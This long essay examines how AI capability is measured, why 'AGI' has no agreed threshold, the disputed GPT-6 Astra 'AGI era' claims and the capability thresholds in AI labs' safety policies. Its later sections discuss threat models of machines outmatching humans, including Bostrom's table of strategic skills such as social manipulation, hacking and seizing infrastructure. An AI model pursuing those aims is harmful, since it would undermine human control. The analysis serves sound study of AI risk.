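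Replying to Lewis on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recommends taking the logarithm of the horizon because it gives a straight line. Lewis answers that this settles how to draw the chart, but not whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. Another commenter asks whether the shape of the curve matters if every measure is improving fast. For many purposes it doesn't, but it does matter for working out whether progress is speeding up. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum says that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees with Lewis.

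Lewis thinks economic figures are the least bad summary, because money is the natural unit of economic value. But they are no easier to extrapolate. The same commenter calculates that if Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at its current rate, it will equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

### Whether the tests measure ability at all

Even an evenly spaced scale is useless if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and AI tests can lose it in several ways.

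A model may have seen a test's answers during training. To limit this contamination, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, reports top scores only on tasks it keeps fully or partly private (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Companies can still train on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that METR's results depended on only 14 tasks in a crucial range of lengths, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, fields OpenAI has openly trained its coding models for. One or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon. METR enlarged its collection in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

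A test can also be too easy, a problem called saturation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested how well Astra answers without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of 37 benchmarks, which made the S-shaped curve fitted to the results less suitable. AGI Society lists a score of 97.6 per cent for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so even that tier is nearly saturated.

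When models score near the maximum on a test, researchers write a new one and choose tasks that current models fail. ARC-AGI puzzles, for example, are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. A low score on such a test is evidence of a weakness, but it exaggerates how far AI is behind people overall.

Tests also favour work that a computer can mark, so METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. So a time horizon of one working week, measured on checkable tasks, doesn't apply to open-ended ones.

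An IQ is a person's rank among other people, converted to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone with an IQ of 145 scores higher than about 99.9 per cent of people, but isn't 45 per cent smarter than average. A machine's IQ ranks it against people, which is informative only if the test predicts the same things for machines as it does for people.

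In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) doubt that intelligence fits a single scale. They compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark with their scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that the best models on one were not necessarily the best on the other. This is limited evidence, because voters may prefer a pleasant style to a correct answer. Dhar and colleagues propose measuring "generality" instead, as a model's average performance over an environment of tasks. That average still depends on which tasks are chosen and how they are weighted.

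### Which system took the test

ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on unfamiliar puzzle games and scores them by how few actions they need compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, attributes the gap between Astra's scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent to the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. In the standard harness, Astra can keep only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness preserves its private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

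| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did well at every level of effort when its reasoning was preserved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which went from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and a summary of earlier moves.

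These scores describe a model together with its memory, and there is a case for each set-up. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to test every company's model the same way, and it expects a future AGI to manage with that harness. OpenAI recommends the settings that its customers use. OpenAI's choice seems fairer for comparisons with humans, because people remember their thoughts between moves. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. But ARC Prize doesn't treat this as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

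### The human population as a ruler

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to make a common unit out of the human population. They take the 18 ADeLe scales and set each level by how many people in the world could do a task at that level:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of people who would succeed, and B is a base that the researchers estimate for each scale. If B is 10, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a thousand can do is at level 3. Nobody has tested the whole world, so the researchers start with results from school and reasoning tests. They then ask a language model how the success rate would change for the world population, given its ages, schooling and languages. When they tried this on groups whose results they already knew, the best versions had small errors. On these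 scales, AI is further ahead of humans in knowledge than in other abilities.

This makes levels comparable across abilities, since level 3 in memory is as rare as level 3 in reasoning. Romero and colleagues treat the levels as a ratio scale, but the levels measure rarity. Suppose men's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7. About one man in a thousand is taller than 197 centimetres, and one in a million is taller than 208. The level doubles from 3 to 6, but the height rises by only 6 per cent. The scale also ends just above the best humans, because with a base of 10, a level-10 task is one that only one person in ten billion could do, and fewer people than that are alive.

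### Temperature before thermodynamics

Romero and colleagues point out that many accepted units, such as the metre and James Watt's horsepower, began as agreements. Temperature is the most encouraging precedent, because people ranked things from cold to hot, and used thermometers, long before they had a theory of heat. Early thermometers had some of the same faults as AI benchmarks. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures that people want to measure, which is a kind of saturation. The two liquids also expand unevenly, so thermometers that agree at two fixed points can disagree in between. Lewis, citing Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature*, describes how scientists used their instruments and their theory to improve each other.

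The lack of a unit for intelligence today therefore doesn't show that there can never be one, though Lewis still expects AI to be harder to measure than temperature. Thermometer liquids expand almost in proportion to one another, whereas the shape of AI progress depends on the measure used. Scientists improving thermometers could also rely on water's fixed freezing point, while AI researchers keep replacing benchmarks as models improve. Even with an agreed unit, equal gains might not be equally difficult. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum notes that cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature.

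Thermometers were useful before the theory existed. Even one with unevenly spaced marks could show that today was colder than yesterday. Once someone had marked the freezing point of water on it, it could also show whether a pond was likely to freeze.

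## How a threshold can be crossed while its definition is disputed

A minimum score on each of several ability scales can show whether a machine is good enough for some purpose. Take the earlier invented scores for calculation, language and handling objects, where the human had 6, 6 and 6 and the machine had 9, 9 and 2. An employer who requires at least 5 on every scale will accept only the human, while one who requires at least 8, 8 and 1 will accept only the machine. Neither employer has to decide which candidate is more intelligent, or how much better a 9 is than a 6.

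If one system passes a list of minimum scores, any second system that dominates it passes too, because the second scores at least as high as the first on every item. The same is true of a rule such as "any eight out of ten". Two systems with different strengths can both pass even if neither dominates the other, so people can agree on which systems are past a threshold even when they can't rank them.

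A threshold can also be an effect in the world, such as the loss of a million jobs. Dominance then guarantees only that a better machine than the one that caused the losses could have the same effect if people used it in the same way. They might not, because it might cost too much to run or governments might forbid it.

### Five kinds of threshold

Turing's test is the best-known threshold of resemblance to humans. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years machines would imitate people in typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that questioners took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, as Erika Johnson reports in a university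 article. The questioners were therefore right only 27 per cent of the time, well below Turing's 70 per cent. Resemblance is an exception to the rule about dominance, because a machine can reveal itself by being too good, for example by multiplying two ten-digit numbers in a tenth of a second.

Other thresholds are lists of tasks. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and agreed that this would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Four of the tasks need only what one might expect of an ordinary adult, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh. Two need expert skill, such as writing legal briefs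 that cite no invented cases. The other four, which include Pulitzer-quality books and Nobel-quality discoveries, are at the limit of what the best humans can do. A system has to manage at least two of those four to reach eight, so a machine as capable as an ordinary adult, a good lawyer and a good programmer combined would fail, as would nearly every human.

OpenAI's charter sets an economic threshold for AGI, which must outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This depends on what the systems can do, whether or not anyone employs them. Transformative AI, a term the grant-maker Open Philanthropy adopted in 2016, is defined by its effects, as AI that brings about a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), economists would expect such a change to show up in real interest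 rates, meaning rates after inflation, if investors saw it coming. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies have more reason to borrow and build, which pushes rates up. But rates reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

A fourth type of threshold concerns research. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, described a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Such AI wouldn't need to resemble humans or have abilities that research doesn't use.

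The last type is danger. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A machine could cross this threshold and still be very bad at most other things. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a forum post, argues more generally that an AI doesn't have to be a great composer or art historian to be dangerous, and therefore recommends avoiding the phrase "human-level intelligence".

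### An illustration with three definitions

In the following invented example, three groups define AGI differently, and AI meets their definitions in different years. The years are not forecasts.

| Definition | AI meets it in |
|---|---|
| A: holds its own in any conversation | Year 3 |
| B: does most office jobs as well as a typical employee | Year 6 |
| C: runs a research laboratory for a year without help | Year 10 |

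Until Year 3, all three groups can say that AGI hasn't arrived. From Year 10, assuming AI doesn't lose any of these abilities, all three can say that it has. In between, they disagree, though none of them has to be wrong about what the machines can do. More testing wouldn't settle the argument, because the groups already agree on the test results.

Suppose the event with the greatest consequences is the one in Year 6, in the middle of the dispute, when most office workers find that a machine can do their job. People who start preparing for AGI when the first group announces its arrival will be three years early, and people who wait for everyone to agree will be four years late.

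### The heap and the Bay Area

Philosophers have studied disputes like this for a long time. The puzzle of the heap, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides, goes as follows:

1. One grain of sand is not a heap.
2. Adding one grain never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap.
3. So a million grains are not a heap.

The conclusion is plainly false, so the second step must be wrong, even though nobody can name the grain that makes the difference. The same flaw would invalidate an argument that AI will never reach AGI because no single improvement could turn a machine without general intelligence into one that has it.

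One answer to the puzzle is supervaluationism, which the philosopher Kit Fine developed in 1975. A vague word has many acceptable precise definitions. A sentence that uses the word is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. In the illustration, "AGI has arrived" is false until Year 3, true from Year 10 and neither in between. Oddly, "AGI arrived in some particular year" is true on every definition, and therefore true, even though no year can be named as the one. Timothy Williamson defends a rival theory, in which "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can know. Both theories imply that one grain isn't a heap and a million grains are, and the argument about thresholds relies only on that.

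In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AI crossing a disputed threshold to driving into the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Someone driving there from Sacramento enters the official nine-county region soon after the town of Davis, among fields far from the bay. People who count only places near the water would say the Bay Area begins at Vallejo, about forty miles further on. Both sides agree that San Francisco is in the Bay Area, and the driver can get there without settling where the region begins.

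AI changes in many ways at once, unlike the drive along one road or the heap that grows one grain at a time. In 1964 the philosopher William Alston distinguished vagueness of degree, as with "heap", from vagueness about which of a word's several conditions are necessary. "AGI" is vague in both ways. People disagree about how good a machine must be at reasoning, and about whether it needs a body, a lasting memory or goals of its own. Even "human-level" has several meanings. In the comments on *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, one reader takes it to mean the average human, and another anyone from the 10th percentile upwards. The author points out that no human has human-level intelligence if it means being the best at everything.

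Because of this second kind of vagueness, the dispute may never end. If any condition someone proposes counts as part of an acceptable definition, there will always be one that AI hasn't met. Everyone can agree that AI has crossed the threshold only if no new definitions can be added to the list of acceptable ones.

### General intelligence without a bright line

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. They define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and conclude that the language models of the time already had it. They grant that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but write that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial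 General Intelligence Here?*). Humans, for example, clearly have general intelligence, and pocket calculators clearly lack it.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers: ordinary literacy and conversation; expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discoveries. They find that the best models had reached the first two tiers and note that hardly any human reaches the third. They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of thinking. People misremember things and hold biased beliefs, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

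Comparison with clear cases works well for anything that closely resembles one of them. A language model resembles a human in some respects and a calculator in others, as expected if its intelligence is "strange" in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense. So the argument depends on which resemblances count, and people disagree about that. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and answers both yes and no to the question in the *Nature* title.

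Several philosophers replied in the comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story argues that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent, because they define general intelligence by what humans can do but, when critics mention tasks that need a body, dismiss that requirement as biased towards humans. Kenny Easwaran questions the assumption that humans have general intelligence. Tim Maudlin objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. He argues that a large enough table listing the right response to every possible input would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. He concludes that it is reasonable to consider how a machine produces its answers.

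In a related argument, Vannacci (2026) claims in *AI and the human mind* that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation for what they do, but that we do have one for language models, since engineers built them to predict text. But knowing what a model was trained to do doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem, and Bergen admits that researchers don't understand why their methods succeeded. It is also unclear what Vannacci would conclude about people if neuroscientists explained the brain completely.

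Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that "AGI" originally meant flexible and reliable competence in new situations, which good benchmark results don't establish. They cite an experiment in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The models and people often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models stayed confident. So a model that matches people on a test may not match them elsewhere. A later result undercuts another part of their case. They described the mathematical problems that AI had solved by then as mostly a matter of recombining known techniques, but in September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as Live Science reported in *Why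 would you ruin your career?* (2026).

How a machine produces its answers matters a great deal to whether it understands anything, but much less to whether it crosses a threshold of effect or danger. If Maudlin's table could be built, it could do a typist's job or break into a bank's computers as well as any intelligent being. For those thresholds, the way a machine works is relevant mainly as evidence of how it will behave in untested situations.

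### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) connects the announcement with the definition in OpenAI's charter, but Brockman did not show that Astra meets that definition. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had reached AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any more and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He was more direct in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026), recorded before the launch: "For me personally, I do think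 we're there."

A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He praised Astra and added that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. He made the first in March, because of the popularity of AI agents, and in August he called AGI a senseless milestone, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

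AGI Society pointed out on 10 September that neither man had given a definition or a test. It added that no test of AGI is generally accepted, and compared Astra with many that researchers have proposed. Turing's test requires a machine to hold a conversation, Nilsson's requires it to do ordinary paid jobs, and the "coffee test", credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires it to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which takes a robot body. For some of the tests, only results from earlier GPT models were available. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Neither score shows whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because the share of test tasks a model completes is not the share of paid work it could do.

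AGI Society also warned against giving Astra credit for other systems' work. According to OpenAI, a more capable, unreleased model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra formalized and checked it. The discovery therefore counts toward whether AI as a whole has passed some threshold, but not toward whether Astra is AGI.

Researchers who spoke to journalists about AGI that month applied different standards (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026; Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*).

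| Researcher | Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google | An open-ended range of tasks, which language makes possible | Language models had reached it by 2023 |
| Toby Walsh, University of New South Wales | All human cognitive abilities | Very unlikely that Astra has reached it |
| Joscha Bach, California Institute for Machine Consciousness | Learning and reasoning better than people after reading far less | Not reached |
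| Rebecca Johnson, University of Sydney | None, because no definition is stable enough to apply | No basis for the claim |

This looks much like the middle period of the illustration. AI had met some definitions and not others, and the researchers disagreed more about what should count than about what Astra could do. Walsh offered to eat his hat if nobody could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Someone may well find such a task, but a machine could fail that test indefinitely and still do most of the world's work.

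On the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof five days later. The proof is a strong candidate for the task that asks for a Nobel-quality discovery with little or no human involvement. Astra's role in checking it is also relevant to another task, translating published proofs into a form that a computer can verify. One proof isn't enough for that task, because the test the bettors have discussed requires the AI to get all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics right. The judges don't have to decide until after the end of 2027.

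OpenAI had far less trouble with its danger threshold. Before the launch, it determined that Astra's cyber abilities could reach the critical level and slowed the release to add safety tests. It then designated Astra as its first model at that level and let only a small group of trusted testers use the strongest cyber abilities. The definition of "critical" also has vague words, such as "well-protected", but it specifies one kind of ability and why it matters, and the company could act on it the same week its president called AGI fuzzy.

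### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. Nobody had to decide whether the company's models were AGI, or what intelligence is, because the threshold depends on the pace of progress.

The statement has a different weakness. The policy counts a speed-up that the company either observes or expects, and Anthropic based its conclusion "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", explicitly not on what current models had been observed to do. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, but the company's claim goes beyond that estimate by making a judgement about the future.

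Counting expectations makes sense because a threshold is meant to give people time to prepare, and one that waits for the full effect may leave them none. But outsiders find a claim about expectations hard to check. If Astra fails to break into a test network, that is evidence against its cyber rating. By contrast, if Anthropic's progress doesn't accelerate in 2027, the forecast will have been wrong, but it will still be true that in November 2026 the company expected it to accelerate. Anthropic therefore replaced a dispute about the meaning of a word with one about the quality of a forecast, which is more useful because it will eventually be settled by evidence.

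### Testing a threshold that nobody has agreed on

A critic might object that if nobody can define AGI, nobody can test whether a machine has reached it, and the warning that AI might cross that threshold is meaningless. Rebecca Johnson takes a similar view of Astra, which she thinks hasn't reached AGI because there is no stable definition or measurement to judge it by.

The objection is right about bare announcements like Huang's. If someone says that AGI has arrived but won't say what would show otherwise, nobody can test the claim. But the lack of a definition is a reason to withhold judgement, not to conclude that AGI hasn't arrived.

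The objection is also mistaken because AGI has too many definitions, rather than none. Each of the three definitions in the illustration can be tested, and so can Turing's 70 per cent and the bet's eight tasks out of ten. Together, the results settle some cases even though the term is vague. A machine that meets every serious definition is AGI, and one that meets none isn't. If a machine meets only some of them, the only answer to "Is it AGI?" is the list of results, which anyone who has to make a decision can use.

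A precise definition still doesn't guarantee a good test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy optimization of its prompts, the instructions testers give it. The same model scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one set of software around it and 99.9 per cent with another. Even with a clear minimum score of 90 per cent, people would argue about which result to use, though how to run a test is easier to settle than what intelligence is.

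### Value judgements and shifting definitions

Rebecca Johnson also criticizes the content of OpenAI's definitions. She argues that what counts as "economically valuable work" depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, and that the phrase leaves out things such as care, ethical judgement and democratic reasoning. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans are meant, at which tasks, and with what tools.

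Another problem with the economic definition is that AI can move the threshold. Suppose machines translate so cheaply that the price of translation falls almost to nothing. Translation then makes up a smaller share of the value of all work, and the jobs machines can't do make up a larger share. If value is measured at current prices, AI could keep taking over jobs without ever outperforming humans at "most" valuable work. Measuring value at the prices of a fixed date, such as 2020, would solve this.

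Setting any threshold requires a judgement about what matters, so making a value judgement isn't a fault in itself. Governments make one when they choose a speed limit or a safe level of lead in water. OpenAI's charter sets a reasonable standard for judging when machines will transform the labour market, but a poor one for judging whether they can be trusted to look after a child. It is a mistake to treat a result on the first question as an answer to the second.

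The more serious charge is that people move the definition to suit themselves, and there is evidence of movement in both directions. Musser writes that researchers used to redraw the boundary after every advance to keep machines on the far side, and that AI companies now try to remove it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that weaker definitions of AGI appeared as commercial incentives grew. Chen and colleagues complain instead that industry leaders demand more of machines than of people, asking for perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries because those would be profitable. Altman, whose company made AGI its mission, has recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

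Money has also depended directly on what counts as AGI, since an earlier agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied contract terms to its arrival. A treaty that banned AGI would similarly tempt governments to define their own systems as something else.

These motives are a reason to distrust announcements, but they don't affect what the machines can do. If a company lowers its definition of AGI, its machine is called AGI sooner but reaches every other threshold when it would have anyway. Shifting definitions do damage when a contract, a law or a safety policy depends on them, because the definition then determines whether anyone has to act. The remedy is to define the threshold in advance by specific abilities or effects, and to let someone without a stake judge whether AI has met it.

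The bet between Marcus and Brundage comes close to this. They published the ten tasks three years before the deadline, and a panel they both agree on will decide the result. But they have already clarified how good the obituaries must be and softened the mathematics task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it.

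## Which abilities an AI would need to outmatch humans

Machines have crossed many thresholds of ability without endangering anyone. Pocket calculators have been better than any human at arithmetic for about fifty years, and computers have beaten the best chess players for about twenty. So the claim that a machine endangers humans once it passes "any" minimum level of ability is false if it means that crossing every such threshold is dangerous.

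The claim becomes defensible if "some" replaces "any". There may be some set of abilities, short of all of them, that would let a machine outmatch humans if it were better than humans at each one. Outmatching humans here means having the advantage in a contest with them. Whether this would give the machine power also depends on what it controls and what it is trying to do. Calculators don't refute this version, since nobody thinks that arithmetic alone is such a set. But the claim is empty until someone names the set. Several different sets could also each be sufficient, so finding one thing a machine can't do doesn't prove that it is harmless.

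### Machines that design better machines

The oldest candidate is the ability to design machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (I. J. Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. This argument relies only on the machine's skill at design. A machine that was better than every engineer at designing machines would start the same process even if it were worse than humans at unrelated tasks.

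The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this into an argument with explicit premises. His first version assumes a single measure of intelligence, and he grants that "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" makes no sense without a way to compare systems. He then gives a second version, under the heading "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", which runs roughly like this:

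1. There is some ability G, and we can create machines that have more of it than we do.
2. A system with more G is also better, at least in proportion, at creating systems with G.
3. There is an ability H that we care about, and a high enough level of G always brings any given level of H.
4. So, unless something stops these systems from using their abilities, both G and H will rise far above human levels.

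Suppose humans have 100 units of G and can build a machine with 110. By the second premise, that machine can build one with at least 121, and so on. The 49th machine in the series has more than a hundred times as much G as we do, and by the third premise, H will rise too.

Every comparison in this argument is between two systems on one ability. Chalmers suggests programming as G and some particular kind of reasoning as H. The machine could be worse than a child at everything else, because the argument doesn't require weighting abilities and combining them into a measure of overall intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection about arbitrary lists and weights therefore doesn't apply.

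The argument needs a scale for G on which ratios are meaningful, because "in proportion" compares ratios. Suppose four successive machines score 8, 16, 32 and 64. On a second scale that uses the base-2 logarithms of those scores, they score 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each machine's score is double the last on the first scale, but on the second the gains shrink from 33 per cent to 25 and then 20, so the second premise is true on the first scale and false on the second. Chalmers recognizes this problem and restricts the argument to measures that roughly match our intuitions, but people's intuitions about the size of a gap often differ, as Yudkowsky's and Hofstadter's did about Einstein.

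Crossing a threshold requires less than an explosion does. G only has to rise high enough to bring the required level of H, and whether that happens doesn't depend on the choice of scale. G will fall short if progress levels off too early. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, an improvement of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain never reaches 22 per cent, however many machines follow.

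The third premise could also fail. Chalmers calls it a substantive question which abilities rise with G, and finds the connection more plausible for doing science than for being happy. He softens the premise by requiring only that the connection hold within one type of system, and that G correlate with the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a brilliant programmer with no talent for chemistry might write a program that is good at it. The evidence from today's AI is mixed. Benchmark scores in different subjects tend to rise together, but Epoch AI found that Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

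### Bostrom's strategic skills

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom lists six skills that would matter most to a machine pursuing its own goals.

| Skill | What it covers | What it could make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on improving thought | Becoming more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals despite clever opponents |
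| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Recruiting human help |
| Hacking | Finding and using flaws in computer systems | Taking over computers, money or infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Building weapons or means of surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that people pay for | Earning money |

The list leaves out most of what people do well, such as making music, cooking and looking after children. Its first skill could serve as Chalmers's G, and the other five are the kind of H that people worry about. Bostrom thinks a machine with the first skill could use it to acquire the rest. He also finds it conceivable that a specialized engineering system would be skilled only at technology research.

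Bostrom compiled the list by asking what would help a machine reach its goals, so it is an untested hypothesis about which abilities are sufficient. It is reasonable to think that all six together would be enough, because they are largely the skills people use to compete with one another. It is much less clear that any one of them would be enough alone. A machine that was bad at planning could do enormous damage by hacking and still lose a long contest with people who adapted to it.

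### What humans have that chimpanzees lack

Humans and chimpanzees are the usual example of one kind of mind outmatching another. Yudkowsky and Soares use it in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on their book's website. They agree with critics that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that more of it may not always bring more power, and that abilities can run into bottlenecks. But they reply that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans still far outmatch chimpanzees. They see no reason for the limits on AI to lie close to the human range.

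The critic they cite, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, objected in a 2015 review of Bostrom's book that Bostrom treats intelligence as one-dimensional and potentially infinite. The chimpanzee comparison answers this well because it works without a scale, but it doesn't answer another of Davis's objections. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small change in the brain gave humans spectacular power. Davis replied that much larger changes earlier in evolution had no such effect. He asked what would follow if the gap between a superintelligence and us were like the gap between elephants and mice, which are doing very well despite having far less brainpower.

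So anyone who uses the comparison has to say which human ability made the difference. Esther Herrmann and colleagues looked for it in a 2007 study in *Science*, by comparing the average scores of the 106 chimpanzees and 105 young children described earlier, along with those of 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included keeping track of hidden rewards, judging quantities and using tools. The social ones included copying a solution after a demonstration, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. The average shares of correct responses were about as follows:

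| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Among the social tasks, the children's lead was widest in learning from a demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialized social skills that appear early and let children absorb their culture's knowledge. The test may exaggerate the gap, because all the demonstrators were human and the apes had to learn from another species. The result also describes only toddlers. Adults are far ahead of chimpanzees on physical problems too, but they have had years of learning from other people.

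The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans have succeeded mainly because of accumulated culture. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders starved in the Australian interior in 1861 among people who lived there comfortably. The explorers ate the same fern as the local people but didn't know how to prepare it safely. They were no less intelligent, but they lacked knowledge built up over many generations. Human brains have also changed little in the past ten thousand years, while the population has grown from a few million to more than eight billion.

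If Henrich is right, the chimpanzee comparison is weaker evidence that a cleverer individual mind would outmatch humans. One human raised alone in a forest wouldn't outmatch chimpanzees by much, and a machine would have to compete with everything that humans have learned together. AI could still be dangerous on this view, because language models already learn from much of what people have written, and developers can copy a model as often as they like. The cultural view also makes it important to be able to learn from others, keep what one has learned and pass it on. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, so the ability to keep what one has learned was missing, at least in 2025.

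### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI research is the most obvious real candidate for Chalmers's G. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI already contributes to that research at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks on data about the company's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

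Scores on the main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Such an index has no natural unit, so a change in pace may partly reflect a change in the tests.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. For example, if Anthropic went from one unit of progress a year to two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the added unit, and the company would have reached 1.2 without it. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at the estimate.

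Two critics offer other explanations. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli borrows a formula in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

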